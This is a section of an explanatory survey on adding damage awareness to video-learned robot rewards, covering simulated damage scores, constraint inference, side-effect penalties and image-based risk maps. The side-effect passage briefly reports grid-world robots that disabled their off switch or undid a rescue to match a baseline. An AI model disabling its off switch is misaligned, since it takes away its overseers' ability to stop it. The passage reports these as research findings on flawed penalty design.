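A progress reward that doesn't respond to damage may still be usable if something else does. Besides giving reward models examples of failure, researchers have tried measuring damage directly, working out rules from what people avoid, penalizing lasting changes of any kind, and predicting danger from an image. An engineer could use the result to subtract a penalty from the progress reward, but would have to decide how much progress should offset a broken vase. Alternatively, the robot could discard dangerous movements before the progress reward scores the rest, so that no amount of progress could make up for a breakage. Nobody seems to have tried either approach with TCN, VIP, DVD, LIV or RoboCLIP, so how well they would work is partly guesswork.

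### Measuring damage in a simulator

*OopsieVerse*, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, simulates damage in two household simulators that don't otherwise model it. The robot and every tracked object start with a health of 100. Force, heat or liquid beyond a set limit lowers that number, and the health of an object with several parts is the lowest health among them.

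To calculate damage from force, the software splits the contact forces on an object into those along the direction in which it is accelerating, F∥, and those at right angles to it, F⊥. A knock mostly adds to F∥, while squeezing or pressing mostly adds to F⊥. The health lost at each moment is

damage = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − L, 0)

where L is the limit, α and β set how much each kind of force counts, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond the limit. For a vase, the researchers chose α = 1, β = 0.5, L = 30 and Λ = 10. If the robot's elbow hits the vase with F∥ = 36 and F⊥ = 4, the load is 38. That is 8 over the limit, so the vase loses 80 points of health. A touch with a load of 28 would cost nothing, and neither would the 38 if it landed on a coffee cup, which has a limit of 150. Heat and liquid have similar formulas, though only one of the two simulators can compute them.

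The robot's reward at each step is then

reward = task reward − w × (damage from force, heat and liquid)

where w is the weight on damage. The researchers trained robots with and without the damage term on three tasks. Safe completion here means finishing the task with every object's health above 95.

| Task | Starting point | Safe completion without the damage term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a plate on a counter | No prior training | Almost 0% | Over 80% |
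| Move a cup of water | A program that had copied 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe | 20% | 100% |
| Put a cereal box on a shelf of fragile objects | A fixed program, with only its random input adjusted | 13% | 33% |

In the clearest case, the robot moved the cup successfully on every attempt before the extra training, but safely on only a fifth of them. The gain on the shelving task may be smaller because adjusting the random input can only select from movements the existing program could already produce.

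These results show that an optimizer can learn care when the reward includes it, but the task rewards were written by hand, so the results don't show whether a reward learned from human video could replace them. For the plate and the cup, the task reward was the negative distance to a target position plus a bonus for success, and for the shelf it was one point on completion. People also had to set the damage limits for each object. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that language models could do much of it. Setting limits is still less work than writing a reward for every task, since a vase needs only one set of limits no matter how many tasks take place around it.

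The health values can also be used to measure how rough existing robots are. GR00T, a general-purpose robot control program from NVIDIA, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of trials but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of trials, but without damage in only 8%. Judged by completion alone, both tasks would seem nearly solved. Strain on the robot's own arm counts as damage, and any loss of health disqualifies a trial, so a trial could count as damaging even if the door would not have broken. The figures also depend on limits set by hand.

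The researchers also tested two control programs on a real arm. Each program had 10 trials at shelving a cereal box and 10 at pouring water near a laptop. One had learned from simulated demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health values. The other had learned from a larger pool, minus every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. They finished the tasks about equally often, in 70% and 75% of trials, but the program trained on filtered demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for the other. This is good evidence that simulated damage can lead to more careful behavior on real hardware. It doesn't test the reward formula, because both programs learned by copying demonstrations.

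Combining the damage term with VIP would be simple in a simulator, where VIP would score the simulated camera images and the software would subtract the damage. Choosing w is harder. In the earlier example with a discount of 0.98, the hasty route earned about 1.02 more than the careful one before counting the vase. If the 80-point knock comes on the last of the hasty route's eight steps, w has to be at least 0.015 for the careful route to earn more. At that weight, the hasty route would still earn more if it caused only a 10-point chip. Because VIP's distances have no fixed scale, another training run might produce distances twice as large, and w would have to double too. The appendix to *OopsieVerse* describes an alternative that doesn't need a fixed weight, in which the robot maximizes the task reward while keeping expected total damage below a set limit.

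The damage term covers the object being handled and everything else the simulator tracks. It also accounts for force, which camera images show poorly. A near miss carries no penalty, but a robot that practices with some randomness in its movements will sometimes hit the vase when its path passes close by, so on average the penalty still favors keeping a distance. A real arm has no health values to read, so the robot has to learn to be careful in the simulator.

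### Inferring rules from what people avoid

If people take a longer route around a vase, that is evidence that they mind breaking it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for finding constraints, which are rules that forbid certain positions, movements or features of a scene. It starts from a map of what is possible, a reward for the task and a set of demonstrations. It uses the same model of choice as the earlier detour example, so the probability that a person takes route ξ is

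P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where R(ξ) is the route's score and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route removes it from Z, which makes every remaining route more probable. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the demonstrators did.

As an invented example, take four routes for carrying the cup to the coaster and five people who each carry it once.

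| Route | Score | Expected share with no constraint | People who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, close beside the vase | 10 | 47% | 0 |
| Around the left | 9.5 | 29% | 3 |
| Around the right | 9 | 17% | 2 |
| Lifted high over everything | 8 | 6% | 0 |

A rule against passing close to the vase removes 47% of the probability. Each remaining route becomes 1.9 times as likely, so the five observed choices together become about 25 times as likely. A rule against lifting the cup high would make them only 1.4 times as likely, because few people would have lifted it high anyway. A rule against going left is impossible, since three people went left. The procedure therefore picks the rule about the vase.

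It then repeats the search with that rule in place. If it kept running, it would eventually forbid everything that nobody happened to do, including the high lift, so Scobee and Sastry stop it when a new rule barely improves the match with the demonstrations.

The test used 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares and received only the walkers' paths. It correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three squares that should have been free. The reward for walking came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method worked partly because it could compare walks with and without the obstacle, which everyday video rarely allows.

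The procedure outputs a rule instead of a penalty, so it doesn't need to estimate how much people mind breaking a vase, which can't be determined exactly from their detours. But it requires demonstrations without violations, so it can't learn the rule if even one person in the collection brushes past the vase. It also can't find a rule that nobody had a reason to break. In a simulated test, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally backwards because that move would never have been useful.

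Raw video provides little of what this calculation needs. Software would have to track the hand, the cup and the vase in three dimensions and work out which other routes the person could have taken. Someone would also have to supply a list of candidate rules, such as "keep the cup 20 centimeters from a vase" or "move a full cup slowly". The method allows rules about actions as well as positions, so it could in principle capture some of how a person moves.

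A progress reward could supply the task score, but it would need to favor shorter routes. VIP without discounting gives all four routes the same total because they end with the same image. Each route would then have an expected share of 25%, and the rule about the vase would explain the data no better than the rule about lifting. Discounting would fix this. The progress reward should also be learned from scenes without a vase. If its training videos already contained the detours, it might score a detour as normal progress, leaving nothing for a constraint to explain.

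Later work has removed some of the restrictions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. This suits a route with a one-in-four chance of an accident better than an all-or-nothing rule does. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) adapts the method to continuous movement, aiming to use recordings of people, but analyzes it on a simulated pendulum. In principle, a robot that has such rules can easily combine them with any of the five rewards. Its planner drops candidate movements that break a rule and chooses the highest-scoring one that remains.

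### What an undisturbed room reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a robot should learn from the state in which it finds a room, because the people who live there have already arranged it to suit themselves. For example, a vase still standing in a busy room is evidence that people walked around it, even if no one filmed them.

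Suppose, for illustration, that someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 5% chance of breaking it each day, and a careful person has a 0.1% chance. The vase has a 4.6% chance of surviving 60 days with the first person and about a 94% chance with the second, so an intact vase after 60 days is about 20 times as likely if the person is careful. Footage without breakages fits many reward functions equally well, and this inference avoids that problem only by adding the knowledge that careless people would have broken something.

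Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, a person, Alice, has crossed a room with a vase in the middle, and the robot has to reach a purple door. Its written reward covers only reaching the door. The algorithm considers the paths Alice could have taken and works out which reward functions make the room's current state likely. It infers that broken vases are bad, and the robot goes around the vase. It also infers a slight positive reward for carpets because many of the likely paths cross them.

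The method can distinguish some wanted changes from unwanted ones. In another room, a toy train is still running and one of two batteries is gone. The algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run and doesn't mind using up batteries, so the robot fetches the remaining battery when the train needs it.

The algorithm fails when it is given Alice's starting point and the vase is far from any route she would have taken. Even a careless person would have left that vase intact, so its condition is not evidence that she was careful. The algorithm therefore gives broken vases almost no weight, and the robot walks through the vase on the way to its own goal. If Alice's starting point is uncertain, the algorithm also considers paths that would have hit the vase.

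Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to the written one, with a weight that they tuned. A reward learned from video could replace the written one. The inferred reward would then cover side effects, including damage to the cup if the cup's condition were one of the features. It would not cover the manner in which the robot acts, because that leaves no trace in the room. Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, because the algorithm needs an exact model of how the room changes and hand-written features such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with trained networks and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. This is a step towards using camera images, but the result was for a movement skill, not for protecting objects outside the task.

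### Checking each movement before making it

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) combines learning from a human video with a separate check for danger. The robot, a wheeled base with an arm, watches one person do a household task, such as putting an item in a refrigerator. Software tracks the person's body, and a vision-language model divides the video into steps and describes what each step changes. The robot then tries movements close to the person's until it achieves the same changes.

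Bahety and colleagues trained a network for each of five kinds of failure: a collision, excessive force, a lost grip, a dropped object and a joint at its limit. They did this in simulation, where accidents are harmless. Before each movement, the networks estimate the chance of each failure for every option. The robot rates each option by its highest estimate and chooses the one with the lowest rating. If every option is too dangerous, it reverses its last movement and tries something else. After 50 unsuccessful actions it goes back further and changes its grip.

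A person watched the robot attempt seven tasks, five times each, and flagged unsafe actions. With the checks, 0.6% of actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when the robot explored without them. The final success rate was at least 40% on every task. A robot that only copied the person's movements never finished a task, and 13.4% of its actions were unsafe. The people in the videos presumably moved safely, but their movements suited a human body and became dangerous when a robot with a different reach and grip repeated them. Rewards such as TCN's, which encourage a robot to follow a person's path, could therefore lead to unsafe actions even when the person is careful.

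An error rate of 0.6% per action is still high for a long task. If errors were independent, a robot that took 100 actions would have about a 45% chance of at least one unsafe action, though many unsafe actions would strain a joint without breaking anything. The checks also sometimes rejected safe actions, so the robot succeeded less often.

SafeMimic uses a vision-language model, rather than a learned progress reward, to decide whether each step is complete. But its checks don't depend on how the robot measures progress, so they could screen candidate movements before VIP or DVD ranks them. They would cover collisions, drops and force, which includes part of manner, but not spills, because Bahety and colleagues had to list the kinds of failure in advance and didn't include liquid. The simulated training scenes also have to resemble the real ones, and the robot can't undo some failures, such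 as dropping a glass, by reversing its movements.

### Penalizing lasting change of any kind

All of these methods need some description of what can go wrong. Another line of work tries to avoid that by penalizing the robot for closing off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current situation with a baseline, such as the situation if the robot had done nothing. For every possible state s of the world, they ask how easily the robot could reach it from each of the two. The penalty is the average loss:

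d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

In the simplest version, R is 1 if a state is reachable at all and 0 if it isn't.

The coffee table example has four states, since the cup is either at its starting place or on the coaster, and the vase is either intact or broken. If the robot does nothing, it can reach all four. It can also reach all four after delivering the cup without breaking the vase, because it can carry the cup back, so the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase during the delivery, it can't reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

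The robot's reward is the task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a weight. With the earlier scores of 10 for the straight path and 9.5 for the detour, the detour is better for any β above 1. The formula has no term specific to vases. A robot making an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues designed this measure to grow with the amount of damage, because an older penalty was the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. However, it grows by less with each vase, because each breakage puts half of the remaining states out of reach. The first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so a robot that has already broken two vases has little incentive to avoid breaking the third.

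Attainable utility preservation, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with a set of other goals. Its penalty is the average change in how well the robot could achieve each goal. Suppose the robot could fully achieve four goals while the vase was intact. After the vase breaks, the robot can no longer put flowers in it or move it to the windowsill. The robot can still put the cup in the sink, but it can wipe the table only 80% as well because of the shards. The changes are 1, 1, 0 and 0.2, so the penalty is 0.55. This method usually penalizes gains in ability as well as losses.

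Both measures depend heavily on the baseline, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in grid worlds:

- When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it, since eating it would be an irreversible change.
- When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, a robot with a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have done anyway.

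Comparing each action with skipping only that action prevented both. But skipping an action can itself cause harm. Their example is a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the robot would receive no penalty for spilling it. A robot arm could have a similar problem if "doing nothing" meant letting its motors go slack, because it would drop the cup in the baseline too. In another test, penalties that counted only losses led the robot to disable its off switch when the baseline was inaction.

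These penalties and the method of Shah and colleagues have nearly opposite weaknesses. In the room with the distant vase, relative reachability protected the vase because the penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone has walked near it. In the room with the train, it penalized using up a battery, so the robot let the train stop unless the task reward explicitly rewarded keeping it running. A general penalty doesn't distinguish changes people want from changes they don't, so in a kitchen it would count an eaten sandwich as a loss.

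Computation is the bigger obstacle. The exact penalty requires checking whether every state is reachable from every other, which is impossible outside small grid worlds, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states. VIP's distance is meant to reflect how many steps separate two images, but it would estimate reachability poorly because it is the same in both directions. With a discount of 0.98, a distance of d converts to a reachability of 1 − d/50. The earlier figure of 4.8 for a vase that breaks in five frames would therefore give the intact vase a reachability of 0.90 from the broken one, when it should be 0. This would remove about nine-tenths of the penalty for that state. A network that learned distances in each direction separately would be a better match, but it would need examples of changes that can't be undone.

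With a workable approximation, an engineer could subtract the penalty from any of the five rewards. The penalty would cover permanent damage to the cup and to other objects. It would be small or zero for a near miss or a rough but harmless grip.

### Maps of risk from a single image

Vision-language models contain a great deal of knowledge about what is fragile and what liquids ruin. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne et al., 2025) combines that knowledge with videos of careful people. Its system takes an image of a scene and the name of the object the robot is holding, and gives every pixel a risk value. If the robot is holding a cup, a laptop in the scene gets a high value.

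It calculates how safe it is to hold one object at distance d from another by multiplying two numbers:

safety = P(distance below d | safe handling) × P(safe | the two objects)

Chen and colleagues learned the first number from seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, in which a person moved objects around other objects naturally and safely. A depth camera recorded how far apart the objects were. The second number comes from ChatGPT, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

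Imagine that the robot holds the cup 20 centimeters from a laptop. If only 10% of the distances in the videos were shorter than that, and the rating for the pair converts to 0.4, the safety is 0.04 and the risk is 0.96. For a notepad, the two numbers might be 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a risk of 0.46. (These figures are invented, and they leave out a small adjustment for distance.)

This method doesn't require footage of accidents, because the videos show how much distance people keep and the language model identifies which pairs of objects are dangerous. However, the full formula should also divide by how often handling of any kind, safe or unsafe, brings the two objects that close, and estimating this would require unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues drop that term by assuming that, apart from safety and the demands of a task, distances don't depend on what the objects are. If a person keeps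 a cup away from a laptop only because the coaster is at the other end of the desk, the map will wrongly count the gap as caution.

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues showed 17 people videos of a cup moving to different places in two scenes. The system picked the same most and least risky options as they did in both scenes. When asked directly, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini often gave different answers from people about the shelf scene, but they were given only the first and last frame of each video, while the risk system used 20. The test also covered only two scenes, which is very few.

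The robot test provides stronger evidence. A planner used the maps to set a minimum distance from each object in 16 situations, and 14 people rated the resulting movements. They gave one of the two best ratings to 88% of the planner's movements and 85% of the movements that a person steered by remote control. For GR00T and another control program, both trained on about 30 careful demonstrations, the figures were 14% and 13%. An explicit estimate of risk made the robot careful, but copying careful people again did not, at least with so few examples.

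Risk maps fit well with video-learned rewards because both work from images. DVD's planner already predicts what the camera will show for each candidate movement, and a risk map could score the same predictions. It would penalize a near miss even if the vase stays upright, which neither the goal image in VIP nor a penalty for lasting change can do. But penalizing the risk at every step can favor a hasty route over a careful one. If the careful route takes 20 steps at a risk of 0.2 and the hasty one takes 8 steps at 0.4, the totals are 4 and 3.2. Subtracting only the highest risk along the route would avoid this.

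The maps mainly supply one element of manner, distance from other objects, which reduces the chance of side effects. A cup that passes the laptop at a given distance gets the same risk at any speed. A map drawn on an image can also give a planner inaccurate information about physical space. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) notes that a cup of water near a laptop is less dangerous if a shelf shields the laptop, and builds a three-dimensional map that accounts for such barriers. In household simulations, its method reduced exposure to these risks compared with planning that only avoids collisions.

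Risk also depends on the task, since moving a full cup past a laptop is different from pouring water on it. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model both the scene and the instruction. The model first checks whether the robot should refuse the task because it could end in irreversible harm. If not, it lists the pairs of objects to keep apart, and the system adjusts the robot's path as it moves. Such a system could run alongside any of the five rewards without changing how they score progress, and it is the only one of these additions that can refuse a task.
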